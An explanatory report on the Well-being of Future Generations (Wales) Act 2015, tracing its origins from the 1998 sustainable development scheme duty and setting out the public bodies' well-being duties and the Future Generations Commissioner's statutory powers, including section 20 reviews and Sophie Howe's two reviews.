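# The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales: Origins and Statutory Powers under the 2015 Act

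## How did Wales come to legislate for future generations?

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires the Welsh Government and other public bodies in Wales to carry out sustainable development and publish objectives showing how they mean to do it. The Act also created the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, an independent office-holder who speaks for the interests of people not yet born and monitors how far public bodies take account of those interests. The Commissioner can advise, review and recommend, but cannot overrule anyone.

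Wales has had its own legislature only since 1999. The National Assembly for Wales, which became the Senedd, or Welsh Parliament, in 2020, began without the power to pass primary legislation. The Government of Wales Act 2006 separated the executive, now the Welsh Government, from the Assembly. After a referendum in 2011, the Assembly could pass primary legislation in the fields Westminster had devolved to it.

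### A duty to have a scheme

From the start, section 121 of the *Government of Wales Act 1998* required the Assembly to make a scheme explaining how it would promote sustainable development in its work. It had to consult on the scheme, report every year on what it had done, and, in the year after each election except the first, assess whether its proposals had been effective. Section 79 of the *Government of Wales Act 2006* transferred the duty to the Welsh Ministers.

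The law did not define sustainable development. The usual starting point was *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of an international commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland, which described it as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The law also set no standard for the government's scheme, so a weak one was enough if it came with an annual report. In *Our central organising principle*, an article from soon after she left office as the responsible minister, Davidson complained that the government had no duty to have a "good" scheme.

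The best evidence of what this produced is the Auditor General for Wales's report, *Sustainable development and business decision making in the Welsh Assembly Government* (Colman, 2010). It examined a decade of decision-making, with fieldwork in 2007 and 2008. Ministers had complied with the law by producing schemes in 2000, 2004 and 2009 and a report every year, but none of the Assembly's subject committees had scrutinised the reports. The government had spent almost six years developing indicators that few officials used. Its management board had a champion for equality and another for the Welsh language, but none for sustainable development. Of the staff surveyed, 70 per cent had never used the framework that the UK's governments shared, and no more than 8 per cent had used the government's own scheme. Officials treated sustainable development as one of many competing priorities, although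 it was meant to help them manage those priorities.

Colman's recommendations concern management culture, financial planning and the conditions attached to grants. He did not ask for a new statute. *Taking the long view* (Messham and Sheard, 2020), a later history of the Act, lists the need to legislate among the audit office's recommendations, which seems to overstate them. The audit showed that the duty was failing, but the conclusion that Wales needed a stronger one came from elsewhere.

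### Davidson's proposal

Jane Davidson was minister for environment, sustainability and housing from 2007 to 2011. In her interview with Messham and Sheard, she gave several reasons for wanting a law. Research on Wales's ecological footprint, the area of land and sea needed to support its consumption, suggested that it would not shrink even if the government delivered everything it planned. She described the climate data reaching a commission she had set up as "absolutely terrifying". In May 2010, the new coalition government in London sent no minister to the tenth-anniversary meeting of the Sustainable Development Commission, the UK-wide advisory body, and within weeks moved to close it. Davidson recalled that on the train home from that meeting she drafted the core elements of a way to protect sustainable development.

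The old duty was to "promote" sustainable development, but Davidson (2021) recalls in *Factoring Future Generations Into Universities' Strategic Intent* that nobody clearly understood what either term meant. She wanted a duty to deliver sustainable development. Her plan, set out in *#FutureGen*, was for this duty to bind the government and all its public services. Auditors would check compliance as they check everything else, and an independent commissioner would be a critical friend with powers to hold the authorities to account.

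Others had argued for a legal duty before Davidson. In 2002 Victoria Jenkins, a law lecturer at Swansea University, evaluated the existing mechanisms and concluded that a government can achieve sustainable development only if it accepts this as its primary aim. She called for "an overriding primary statutory duty" on all public bodies to contribute to it, which she thought would also focus government and teach everyone else what was expected. Davidson later credited Jenkins with the first of three legal contributions to the Act. The second was Andrea Ross's 2010 comparison of the models in Wales, Scotland and Canada, and the third was an outline statute that the barrister Peter Roderick wrote for the environmental charity WWF in June 2011. Jenkins's influence had limits, since the duty Wales eventually enacted is not an overriding one.

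Davidson persuaded Welsh Labour to commit to sustainable development legislation in its manifesto for the May 2011 election, with support from an alliance of some thirty charities and campaign groups. She left politics at that election, before there was a Bill. She told Messham and Sheard that the commitment was a "bombshell" for the colleagues who had to deal with it.

### From manifesto to Bill

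Peter Davies had been the Welsh member of the UK commission since 2005. When it closed, the Welsh Government created the post of Commissioner for Sustainable Futures in April 2011, and Davies held it through changes of minister until 2015. The post had no statutory basis. According to *The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Bill*, a briefing from the Assembly's research service (Whitfield, Jones and Thomas, 2014), the commissioner was to lead, convene and advise, working through a "coalition of the willing".

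The First Minister announced the intention to legislate on 12 July 2011, according to the statement on the White Paper by Griffiths, who was initially the minister in charge of the work. At a meeting in December 2011, organisations supported a law but could not agree on its form. Contributors to a collection from the Institute of Welsh Affairs (IWA, 2012) wanted the law to be easy to understand, and one asked whether it should also repeal laws that stood in the way. A first consultation followed in May 2012 and the White Paper on 3 December 2012. The White Paper proposed a duty on public bodies to make sustainable development their "central organising principle" and a new independent body to support them.

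The work was still called the Sustainable Development Bill when Lewis, the communities minister, published the summary of responses in 2013 and wrote of legislating for sustainable development. By 24 July 2013 it was the Future Generations Bill, as Reece (2013) reported in *Welsh sustainability law to be introduced in 2014*. Messham and Sheard put the change in 2012, which is too early. Accounts also differ on who prompted it. Davidson credits Jeff Cuthbert, communities minister from June 2013, who objected that the old name would mean nothing to his constituents in one of the poorest parts of Wales. Matthew Quinn, a senior civil servant, remembered his superior Clive Bates preferring "well-being" because "sustainable development" had unwelcome associations. Both could be right, since the Act's name has two parts and "well-being" does not appear in the title Reece reported. Moving the bill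 from the environment portfolio to communities probably mattered more than renaming it. Davies thought the move brought in people who cared about social justice, "by accident rather than design".

On 18 February 2014 Cuthbert launched "The Wales We Want", a pilot national conversation about the country that people wished to leave to their children and grandchildren by 2050. Davies led it, working through groups that already met instead of setting up new ones. By the interim report, more than 7,000 people had registered online, a fairly limited form of participation, and over 100 had signed up as "Futures Champions" to carry the discussion into their communities, according to EAUC's *Interim report launched for national conversation*. The exercise was also partly meant to persuade, since by Davidson's account Davies saw that the government had to convince a possibly sceptical public that the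 law was right. Participants still departed from ministers' views by ranking climate change as the most critical issue, which the government did not do at the time.

Cuthbert introduced the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Bill on 7 July 2014, the day the interim report came out. Carl Sargeant, the natural resources minister, took charge of it on 11 September.

### The Commissioner's powers, draft by draft

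Davidson recalls a substantial debate over whether the White Paper's "body" should be a commission that met regularly or a single commissioner with an office and staff, and over what powers an unelected government appointee could legitimately hold over elected councillors. The government chose a single commissioner and was cautious about the commissioner's powers.

Under the Bill as introduced, the Welsh Ministers would appoint the Commissioner for three to five years and could reappoint them once. The Commissioner would promote the sustainable development principle, monitor whether public bodies met their objectives, report annually and publish a larger report every five years. The Commissioner could also make recommendations, which public bodies had to take all reasonable steps to follow. A body could refuse if it had good reason or chose another course, provided it published its response.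 The Commissioner could require information only if it was relevant to making recommendations, and could not open an investigation.

Mick Antoniw, a Labour member, told the Assembly the next day that this was too weak. In the debate, which Whitfield and colleagues reproduce, he objected to the freedom to choose an alternative course and asked for "some power of intervention". Russell George, a Conservative, worried instead about "commissioner proliferation". Oxfam thought the post would matter less if the commissioner could only write reports and was appointed by the government.

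Witnesses told the Senedd's Environment and Sustainability Committee much the same. Several wanted the Commissioner to have sanctions, and many wanted a power of investigation like that of the Children's Commissioner for Wales. Sargeant denied that the power to recommend was weak, arguing that a body that refused a recommendation would have to explain itself in public. When members asked what might count as a good reason for refusing, one of his officials suggested a breach of the law, an existing contract or a lack of capacity, the last of which is a generous exception.

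The committee reported on 28 November 2014 with 32 recommendations, as Minnis (2014), in *Creating a sustainable Wales?*, recorded. On the Commissioner, members asked for:

- cross-party involvement in the appointment, and a single term of seven years
- powers to start inquiries and conduct investigations
- a right to information relevant to every function of the office
- an express duty on any body that rejected a recommendation to justify its decision

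Every committee member supported the aim of the Bill, but a significant number thought it needed so many changes that the government should withdraw it and introduce a new one. As a compromise, the committee recommended approving the Bill only if ministers first agreed to address twelve of its recommendations, including the one on investigative powers.

Members and ministers tabled amendments from December 2014 to March 2015. Compared with the Bill, the Act gave the Commissioner a single seven-year term and a power to conduct formal reviews of public bodies. Davidson presents the review power as the result of a hard campaign by civil society for a right of inquiry. The Act also added the language of guardianship to the Commissioner's general duty, a seventh national goal, "a globally responsible Wales", and cultural well-being alongside the economic, social and environmental kinds. It required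 public bodies to "carry out" sustainable development, whereas the Bill had them "seeking to" achieve things. But the Welsh Ministers kept the power to appoint the Commissioner, and public bodies could still decline the Commissioner's recommendations.

Environmental groups led by WWF wanted carbon targets in the Bill, and a former civil servant told Messham and Sheard that "we nearly lost it at committee stage". Ministers struck a bargain by promising to put carbon budgets into a separate environment law. Every party except the Welsh Conservatives eventually supported the Bill, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2015. A year later, an amendment to section 79 of the 2006 Act removed the old duty to make a scheme.

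### Timing and individuals

To explain why this happened in Wales when it did, Messham and Sheard interviewed ten people in May and June 2017. The interviewees included Davidson, Davies, Cuthbert, Bates, Quinn, a former audit office manager who had moved to the Commissioner's office, and people from public health, local government and a campaigning foundation. Messham and Sheard organised the interviews using the political scientist John Kingdon's multiple streams theory, which holds that a policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics briefly coincide and "policy entrepreneurs" use the opening.

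In Wales, the problem was climate change and the failure of the old duty. The solutions came from the audit office's findings and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The political conditions included the closure of the UK commission, Labour's manifesto and the Assembly's new powers. Davidson and Davies were the chief policy entrepreneurs. Messham and Sheard conclude that no single actor or event produced the Act, but that the people involved were arguably the most important factor.

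The point about timing is the stronger of the two. The 2011 election was the first in which Welsh parties could offer voters primary legislation across the devolved fields, so a minister with Davidson's convictions would not have had a comparable opportunity five years earlier. The study dates the UN goals to a Rio summit in 2010, but that summit met in 2012 and the goals date from 2015. The goals therefore cannot explain the manifesto, though they may have shaped the Bill's later drafts.

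The finding about individuals needs more caution. Messham and Sheard approached 25 people, and 15 declined or never replied. They acknowledge that those they missed were more likely to be sceptical. Most of the ten who took part had worked on the law or in support of it, and two were the entrepreneurs themselves. People in that position tend to remember persuasion and determination. Davidson claims less credit than some of her admirers give her. She calls the title of the Act's "architect" flattering but inaccurate, and attributes her role to obstinacy and holding the right post at the right time.

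### A disputed vocabulary

Davidson regards the Act's breadth as a strength, writing that it is a framework that gives public servants "permission to think differently". Antoniw, who had served as the Welsh Government's senior law officer, was much more critical in June 2025. According to Haines (2025), in *Future generations law 'lacks teeth and funding'*, he told a Senedd committee that the Bill was at first about sustainability, that nobody could say what the word meant, and that the replacement, "future generations", might seem "equally nebulous".

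The first charge, taken literally, is wrong about the finished Act, which turns Brundtland's formula into the sustainable development principle and defines sustainable development as a process of improving well-being in accordance with that principle. But it fairly describes the Bill as it stood in 2014. Friends of the Earth Cymru complained to the Senedd's committee that the Bill scattered the elements of a definition across several sections without bringing them together. Jenkins, giving evidence for the UK Environmental Law Association twelve years after her article, objected that the principle did not link development to the natural resources later generations would need.

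The amendments addressed the first of those complaints better than they addressed Antoniw's criticism. Brundtland's wording does not specify how far ahead "future generations" extends, or how much present needs should give way to later ones. The Act left those judgements largely to the public bodies that set their own objectives under it.

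## What does the Act require, and of whom?

Section 3 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires every public body to carry out sustainable development. Section 2 defines this as the process of improving economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being, in line with the sustainable development principle (section 5) and with the aim of achieving the seven well-being goals (section 4).

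### The well-being duty

Under section 3, each public body "must carry out sustainable development". This must include setting and publishing well-being objectives "designed to maximise its contribution to achieving each of the well-being goals", and taking "all reasonable steps (in exercising its functions)" to meet them.

This is strong language. The word "each" means a body cannot choose only the goals nearest to its own work, so a fire authority has to think about the Welsh language and the National Library has to think about wildlife. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) gives the same reading. But "maximise" applies to the design of the objectives, not their results, and a body must take reasonable steps only towards objectives it set itself. The words in brackets confine those steps to the body's existing functions. Public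 bodies also have to meet the costs of the duty themselves, as Minnis (2026) points out in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*.

Amendments to the Bill took "seeking to" out of the duty itself, but section 5, which governs how a body carries out the duty, still uses softer wording. A body follows the principle if it acts in a way that "seeks to ensure" that present needs do not compromise later ones, in Brundtland's formula, so a body that genuinely tries and fails has still complied. To act in this way, it must "take account of" five matters, which means considering them properly, but it may still decide against them. The Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* (2024), written for regulations that extended the duty to more bodies, states that the Act "does not dictate the decisions public bodies must reach".

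### The seven goals

Section 4 gives each goal a title and a description:

- A prosperous Wales: an innovative, low-carbon society that respects environmental limits, with a skilled population and an economy that provides fair work.
- A resilient Wales: a biodiverse natural environment with healthy ecosystems, and the capacity to adapt to changes such as climate change.
- A healthier Wales: the greatest possible physical and mental well-being, and an understanding of what benefits future health.
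- A more equal Wales: a society in which people can fulfil their potential whatever their background or circumstances.
- A Wales of cohesive communities: communities that are attractive, viable, safe and well connected.
- A Wales of vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language: a society that protects its culture, heritage and language and encourages people to take part in the arts, sport and recreation.
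- A globally responsible Wales: a nation that considers, when it improves its own well-being, whether it may also contribute to well-being worldwide.

None of the goals' descriptions contains a figure or a date. They also vary in ambition, since the health goal is to maximise well-being while the global goal is only to consider it.

The first goal in the 2015 Act originally referred to "decent work". Section 20 of the *Social Partnership and Public Procurement (Wales) Act 2023* changed this to "fair work" from April 2024. The 2023 Act also added to the well-being duty, which probably matters more in practice. According to Law Wales's guide to the 2023 Act, certain public bodies must now seek consensus or compromise with their recognised trade unions, or with other staff representatives where there is no union, when setting and delivering their well-being objectives.

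### The five ways of working

Section 5 lists the five matters a body must take into account. Officials call them the five ways of working, a label the section does not use.

- Long-term thinking: the decision-maker balances short-term needs against the ability to meet long-term ones, especially where a quick remedy may do lasting harm.
- Prevention: the decision-maker considers how spending money or staff time on stopping problems, or stopping them from getting worse, could help to meet objectives.
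- Integration: the decision-maker checks each objective against all seven goals, against the body's other objectives and against those of other public bodies, looking for steps that help one and damage another.
- Collaboration: the decision-maker considers whether working with outsiders, or across departments, would help.
- Involvement: the decision-maker recognises the importance of involving people with an interest in the goals, and of making sure that they reflect the diversity of the population the body serves.

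Public bodies do not apply the five ways of working equally. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) reports evidence from the Institute of Welsh Affairs that involvement and integration appear least often in bodies' well-being strategies. Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University told the committee that public bodies had made "no change" or only "simple changes" to how they involve people. This may be partly because a duty to take account of the importance of something is easy to satisfy on paper.

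### An illustration: childhood obesity

In a hypothetical example, a Local Health Board, the NHS body responsible for health care in one part of Wales, sets reducing childhood obesity over ten years as one of its well-being objectives.

The board chooses the subject itself. The Act sets no target for obesity, and the board could have picked dementia or air pollution instead. But the board must take into account the Welsh Ministers' statutory guidance and the Commissioner's latest Future Generations Report, and seek agreement with its trade unions. Together, its objectives must also contribute as much as possible to all seven goals, so a list of only clinical targets would be hard to defend.

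The board then tests the objective against the ways of working. For the long term, it weighs this winter's demand for hospital beds against the diabetes that today's children may develop in middle age. For prevention, it compares the cost of clinics for children who are already severely overweight with the cost of helping families with feeding and play in the early years. For integration, it finds that safer walking routes to school would also cut car traffic, but that the council's objective of filling empty shops could bring more takeaways. For collaboration, it works with Public Health Wales and the council, which runs schools and decides planning applications. For involvement, it talks to parents and children, including families from the poorest districts in its area. The board must consider all of this seriously, but it could still then put most of the money into clinics.

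Section 7 requires the board to publish a statement with the objective. The statement must explain why the objective will contribute to the goals and how the board applied the principle. It must also set out the steps the board will take, how it will oversee them and allocate money to them each year, and when it expects to meet the objective, a deadline the board chooses itself.

The board must then act on its statement. If it promises an early-years feeding programme and then funds nothing, it needs to show that no reasonable step was open to it. A collapse in its budget might be an adequate explanation, but the programme going out of fashion would not. Whether a court would intervene is a separate matter. The board cannot rewrite school menus or refuse permission for a takeaway, because those powers belong to the council.

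Each year the board must report on its progress and review its objectives. If it decides that the obesity objective is no longer appropriate, it must revise the objective, publish the new version and give its reasons.

The Welsh Ministers must publish objectives within six months of every Senedd election, while most other bodies can choose when to renew theirs after the first set. The Institute of Welsh Affairs found that some bodies' objectives run for more than a decade and others for five years or less. The Commissioner told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that it was "impossible" to assess progress towards the objectives without a common framework, and asked for the law to impose one.

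### Which bodies the duty covers

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales counted 55 public bodies in July 2026. By type, they are:

| Type | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Central government | 1 | The Welsh Ministers |
| Local government | 26 | 22 county and county borough councils; four corporate joint committees, through which councils work together regionally |
| Health | 12 | Seven Local Health Boards; Public Health Wales, Velindre and the Welsh Ambulance Services trust; Digital Health and Care Wales; Health Education and Improvement Wales |
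| Parks and fire services | 6 | Three National Park authorities; three fire and rescue authorities |
| Environment | 1 | Natural Resources Wales |
| Culture and sport | 4 | The Arts Council, the Sports Council, the National Library and the National Museum |
| Other national bodies | 5 | The Commission for Tertiary Education and Research, Qualifications Wales, Social Care Wales, Transport for Wales and the Welsh Revenue Authority |

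Other counts exist because the list keeps changing. The original Act covered 44 bodies. Regulations of December 2021 added the four corporate joint committees, making 48. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 (Public Bodies) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) added eight from 30 June 2024, making 56. In March 2026 one of the eight, the Centre for Digital Public Services, moved into the Welsh Government, leaving 55. The Senedd committee's report of that month still gives 56, and section 6 of the Act still lists the Centre.

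The other seven additions were the Welsh Ambulance Services trust, the two special health authorities in the table and all the "other national bodies" except the tertiary education commission, which had replaced the higher education funding council. Of the eight, only the ambulance trust was set up before 2015. A Senedd committee had recommended a review of the list in 2021. The added bodies had until 31 March 2025 to publish their first objectives. Derek Walker, the current Commissioner, supported the additions but complained that new bodies should come under the Act on the day they are set up, "not as a mop-up exercise". Recent legislation will do this for two bodies that do not yet exist, the Disused Tips Authority and the Office of Environmental Governance Wales.

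Section 52 allows the Welsh Ministers to add only those who exercise public functions. The Welsh Government applies four narrower criteria of its own:

- public money provides more than half of the body's funding
- its work has a significant effect on well-being
- it has strategic functions
- the Auditor General for Wales has the power to audit it

These rules exclude many organisations that operate in Wales. Ordinary private companies have no public functions, and if ministers added a company that had some, the duty would apply only to those functions. Universities and colleges are independent of government and outside the Auditor General's remit, housing associations fail the funding test, and the government considers that inspectorates and tribunals lack strategic functions. Charities are also excluded, which Newport City Council said can hamper collaboration when it commissions services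 from them. The list includes no UK government department, although Westminster controls policing, prisons and most welfare benefits in Wales.

Walker has asked ministers to loosen the criteria so that they can add bodies such as Estyn, the education inspectorate. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, told the committee that the criteria still applied and that the government had not reviewed them. Walker has a reasonable case, since an inspectorate influences what every school prioritises.

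Section 40 requires less of town and community councils, the most local tier of government, than of the bodies that must set well-being objectives, although the Commissioner's report groups them together. A council whose income or spending reached £200,000 in each of the three financial years before the local well-being plan was published must take all reasonable steps towards the plan's objectives and report on them annually. Smaller councils have no duty under the Act.

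### Public services boards

Public services boards produce those local plans. Each council area has a board, whose members are the council, the Local Health Board, the fire and rescue authority and Natural Resources Wales. The board must also invite the Welsh Ministers, the chief constable, the police and crime commissioner, the probation service and at least one voluntary organisation to take part. It must seek advice from a wider group of partners that includes universities and colleges, which have no duty of their own under the Act.

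A board has its own well-being duty, worded much like section 3. It must publish an assessment of economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being in its area, and then a plan with local objectives, due within a year of each council election. It must publish the assessment at least a year before the plan is due. The Vale of Glamorgan Council complained that preparing the two documents takes nearly half of each five-year cycle.

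The Commissioner's July 2026 report counts 12 boards, while both Senedd publications count 13. Boards may merge, and Minnis lists five merged boards covering 14 of the 22 council areas. The other eight areas kept their own boards, which brings the total to 13. The June list does not show the additional merger needed to reach 12, so 13 is the safer number.

The boards have no legal identity beyond their members acting jointly, so they cannot hold money or employ staff and, for now, depend on their members' goodwill. Denbighshire County Council called them a "valuable concept" with little influence over the decisions of better-funded partnerships. Ministers reply that members can pool their resources, although the government acknowledges that they have done so with "varying degrees of success". The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee decided against letting boards hire staff because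 it wanted fewer and simpler partnerships and thought that strengthening one kind would hinder this.

### Indicators and future trends

The Welsh Ministers must publish national indicators to measure progress towards the goals, and set milestones for them. There are 50 indicators and 17 milestones, and an annual report, *Well-being of Wales*, gives the results. These measure Wales as a whole, and public bodies do not have to consider them when monitoring their own work. A health board could therefore meet all its own objectives while the national health figures got worse, and the reporting system would not connect the two.

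Ministers must also publish a future trends report within twelve months of each Senedd election, predicting how well-being in Wales is likely to change. They published reports in 2017 and 2021, and the next is due by May 2027. Public services boards must refer to the report in their assessments where it is relevant, and the Commissioner must take it into account in the Future Generations Report. Although the Act is about the long term, it does not require individual public bodies to consider the report when they set objectives.

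### The Auditor General's examinations

The Auditor General for Wales audits most of the Welsh public sector. Section 15 of the Act also requires the Auditor General to examine every public body at least once in each Senedd cycle and to report the results to the Senedd a year before the election. The auditors assess whether the body followed the sustainable development principle when it set its objectives and took steps to meet them. In the illustration above, they would look at how the board chose and pursued its obesity objective, not at whether obesity fell.

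Audit Wales' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the Auditor General and the Commissioner, describes their roles "in simplified terms": the Auditor General assesses how public bodies apply the sustainable development principle, and the Commissioner assesses what progress they make towards their objectives. The roles can overlap in a formal review under section 20, because the Commissioner can also examine whether a body set its objectives in accordance with the principle.

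The Act requires each office to take account of the other's work, and the memorandum sets out how they do this in practice. The auditors consult the Commissioner on their work programme and during individual examinations. The Commissioner carries out reviews only by exception, using audit findings to judge where one is necessary. The Commissioner invited Audit Wales staff to observe the two reviews completed so far. Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, told the Senedd committee that someone starting with "a blank sheet of paper" would not necessarily design the duties this way. He asked for a broader and simpler remit covering how bodies meet the legislation as a whole, and the committee agreed.

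The Commissioner can require a public body to provide information for a review, but the Act gives the Auditor General no right of access to information for examinations. Other audit laws provide that right at most bodies. The Auditor General did not audit Transport for Wales when the duty was extended, and the Welsh Government expected access there to depend on "explanation and negotiation".

Both offices will soon have less time for this work, because Senedd terms fell from five years to four in 2026. The 2024 regulations gave the Auditor General a longer first period for the eight new bodies. The government expected that period to last until 2030, but Audit Wales now expects it to end in 2029.

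## What must the Commissioner do, and what may the Commissioner do?

Part 3 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* (sections 17 to 28) separates what the Commissioner "must" do from what the Commissioner "may" do. The Commissioner must promote the sustainable development principle, monitor public bodies' objectives and publish certain reports. Advice, research and formal reviews are mostly optional. This gives the Commissioner a lot of freedom to choose subjects, and the two Commissioners to date have completed only two formal reviews in ten years.

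### Appointment and removal

The Welsh Ministers appoint the Commissioner. They must first consult the responsible Senedd committee, but it has no veto. In answers to common questions, the Commissioner says a cross-party group of the Senedd appointed Derek Walker. Members may have taken part in the selection, but the law gives the decision to ministers.

Schedule 2 to the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* sets the Commissioner's term at seven years, so every full term includes at least one Senedd election. The Commissioner is not a servant of the Crown. Members of the Senedd or the UK Parliament, Welsh councillors, members of the advisory panel and the Commissioner's staff cannot hold the post.

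Ministers may dismiss a Commissioner if they are satisfied that the person is unfit to continue, or is unable or unwilling to do the job. Disagreement over policy is not a ground for dismissal. But ministers do not have to consult the Senedd or anyone else first, so the protection is weak for someone whose work includes reviewing them. By contrast, they must consult the Commissioner before dismissing a member they appointed to the advisory panel.

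Sophie Howe, the first Commissioner, served from 2016 to January 2023. She had been a councillor, a deputy police and crime commissioner and a special adviser to two First Ministers. Walker took up the post in March 2023 and will serve until 2030. The Deputy Commissioner can exercise the Commissioner's functions when the post is vacant, as it was between Howe's term and Walker's.

Most members of the advisory panel under section 26 hold other offices. The panel includes the commissioners for children, older people and the Welsh language, the Chief Medical Officer, a non-executive member of Natural Resources Wales, and representatives of trade unions and business. Ministers may add others. The Commissioner may ask the panel for advice at any time and must consult it on the annual report and the Future Generations Report. The Commissioner does not have to take the panel's advice.

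### The general duty

Section 18 gives the Commissioner a general duty to promote the sustainable development principle. In particular, the Commissioner must "act as a guardian" of future generations' ability to meet their needs, and encourage public bodies to take greater account of the long term. For that purpose, the Commissioner must monitor and assess how far public bodies are meeting their well-being objectives.

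The Act uses "guardian" to describe a way of promoting the sustainable development principle, although the word usually suggests someone who can step in to protect a ward. Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the Act makes the Commissioner "a promoter not an enforcer".

The monitoring duty is difficult to carry out. Public services boards must send the Commissioner their assessments, plans and progress reports, but individual public bodies do not have to send their documents or involve the Commissioner when they draft their objectives. The office therefore has to find those documents itself, and it can demand information only during a formal review.

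The Commissioner must also publish an annual report by 31 August that includes an analysis of how effective the Commissioner's work has been, a summary of complaints and a programme for the following year. Every public services board must ask the Commissioner how to follow the principle in its local plan, and the Commissioner must answer in writing within 14 weeks. These requests are likely to arrive close together because the plans all follow the same council elections.

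### Advice and research

Section 19 gives the Commissioner broad but mild powers. The Commissioner may advise or assist public bodies, promote good practice and encourage those bodies to work together. The Commissioner may also help anyone else whose work could contribute to the well-being goals, including businesses and charities, and may research the principle, the goals, the national indicators and related matters that affect well-being in Wales. The Commissioner may charge for advice, but only enough to recover the cost, and may not give anyone money without ministers' approval.

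In February 2026, for example, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2026) wrote to the Welsh Government about a deal it was preparing with the renewable energy industry. Under the recognised standard for onshore wind, developers pay £5,000 per megawatt into local community funds. The Commissioner cited research by the Coalfields Regeneration Trust, a charity, which found that 59 per cent of existing or proposed projects in the south Wales coalfield paid less than this or nothing. He called this "scandalous" and advised ministers to set a compulsory minimum. The Act did not require them to follow the advice or reply to it.

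### A section 20 review, step by step

A review under section 20 is the strongest of the Commissioner's powers. The Commissioner begins by choosing a subject and one or more public bodies. The review must ask how far each body is safeguarding future generations by taking account of the long-term impact of what it does under section 3, the well-being duty. Within that question, the Commissioner may examine:

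- the steps the body has taken, or proposes to take, to meet its objectives
- how far it is meeting them
- whether it followed the sustainable development principle in setting and pursuing them

If the subject overlaps with an investigation by the Public Services Ombudsman or by the children's, older people's or Welsh language commissioner, the two offices may work together and publish a joint report.

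During the review, the Commissioner may require the body to provide any information the Commissioner considers relevant. The body can withhold only what another law forbids it to disclose, which might include confidential patient records. The power does not extend to private companies, so a contractor or an energy developer can decline to help. Part 3 sets no penalty for a public body that refuses.

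After a review, the Commissioner may make recommendations about the steps the body is taking, or about how it should set and pursue objectives in line with the sustainable development principle. The Commissioner must publish a report of the review and send a copy to the Welsh Ministers, even if there are no recommendations, so the Commissioner cannot keep the findings private in return for a promise to improve. Any such bargaining has to happen before a review begins, and Howe told the Senedd committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to produce action.

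### What a body must do with a recommendation

Under section 22, a public body "must take all reasonable steps" to follow a recommendation from a review unless it "is satisfied that there is good reason" not to, or decides on an alternative course of action. Either way, the body must publish its response. If it is not following the recommendation, it must give its reasons and explain what, if anything, it will do instead.

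Walker told the committee that public bodies have to take part in a review and respond to its recommendations, but "they're not required to deliver on those recommendations." That roughly describes what a determined body can get away with in practice, because the body itself judges whether it has a good reason to reject a recommendation, and the Act sets no minimum standard for an alternative course of action.

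As a summary of the law, though, it understates section 22, which requires a body to act on a recommendation unless it has a reason not to or an alternative. A body that publicly accepts a recommendation and then does nothing has neither, so it breaches that duty even though it has responded.

Ministers may issue guidance on how other public bodies should respond, and those bodies must take it into account. The Act sets no deadline for a response.

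Section 22 applies only to recommendations made under section 20(4). The Welsh Government's explanatory notes on *Sections 20 to 22* treat recommendations about the national goals and indicators as a possible result of a review, but the Act deals with those separately, in section 21. The Future Generations Report has a different effect, because sections 8, 9 and 39 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* require bodies and boards to take it into account.

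| Section | What the Commissioner gives | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Advice to a public body, or to anyone else who may contribute to the goals | The recipient does not have to follow it or reply |
| 20(4) | Recommendations to a body under review | The body must take all reasonable steps to follow them, unless it has good reason not to or chooses an alternative, and must publish its response |
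| 21 | Recommendations to the Welsh Ministers about the goals or national indicators | The Commissioner must publish them, but ministers do not have to follow them or reply |
| 23 | Improvements proposed in the Future Generations Report | Public bodies and public services boards must take the report into account when setting objectives, but do not have to follow it or reply |

### Howe's two reviews

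Howe began her first review in March 2020, paused it because of the pandemic and resumed it that October. Its subject was procurement, the buying of goods, services and buildings. In Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Wales' £6bn of public funds not being spent in the interest of future generations* (2021), the office put the annual spending at £6.3 billion. The nine bodies under review were:

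- the councils of Anglesey, Bridgend, Denbighshire, Flintshire and Wrexham
- Cardiff and Vale University Health Board, and Velindre NHS Trust as host of the NHS's shared services
- the National Library of Wales
- the Welsh Government, for its leadership of the others

Howe found that the government had failed to give clear, coordinated leadership and that nobody was monitoring results. She said that for most of the money "we simply have no idea of the outcomes". Staff who wanted to buy with the long term in mind had too little time and support, and the official guidance was too complicated, so they tended to focus on process and short-term cost.

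The Commissioner's *Procuring well-being in Wales*, published on 25 February 2021, encouraged the nine bodies to respond within 25 working days. Its recommendations were only advice for every other public body. The Welsh Government responded after the May election, in a document that refers to a programme published on 15 June. The government accepted four of the 13 recommendations it addressed outright, accepted six in part or with an exception, and chose an alternative course of action for the other three.

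The government's answers show how much room the second exception in section 22 leaves. Howe's main recommendation was a centre of excellence to help public bodies buy well. The government agreed there was a problem and promised a "Discovery Exercise" to examine the idea. She also wanted the next Programme for Government, which states ministers' plans, to explain how ministers would lead on procurement. The government replied that the programme was its "exclusive preserve" and that it would use its procurement policy statement instead.

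Ten of the 13 answers mentioned the Bill that became the *Social Partnership and Public Procurement (Wales) Act 2023*. The Act covers some of what Howe asked for, but this cannot be attributed entirely to the review because the Bill was already in preparation when the government replied.

Howe's second review, which began on 31 January 2022, examined how the Welsh Government itself applies the Act. Senedd Research's *Back to the Future Generations Commissioner* traces the decision to earlier reports by the Commissioner, Audit Wales and a Senedd committee that had all found obstacles inside the government. Her staff held more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants and others.

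According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 review 2022*, the Act's success by then owed more to leadership and commitment than to established processes. Civil servants were enthusiastic about the Act but did not always know how to apply it, and many saw successive crises and a lack of capacity as barriers to long-term thinking.

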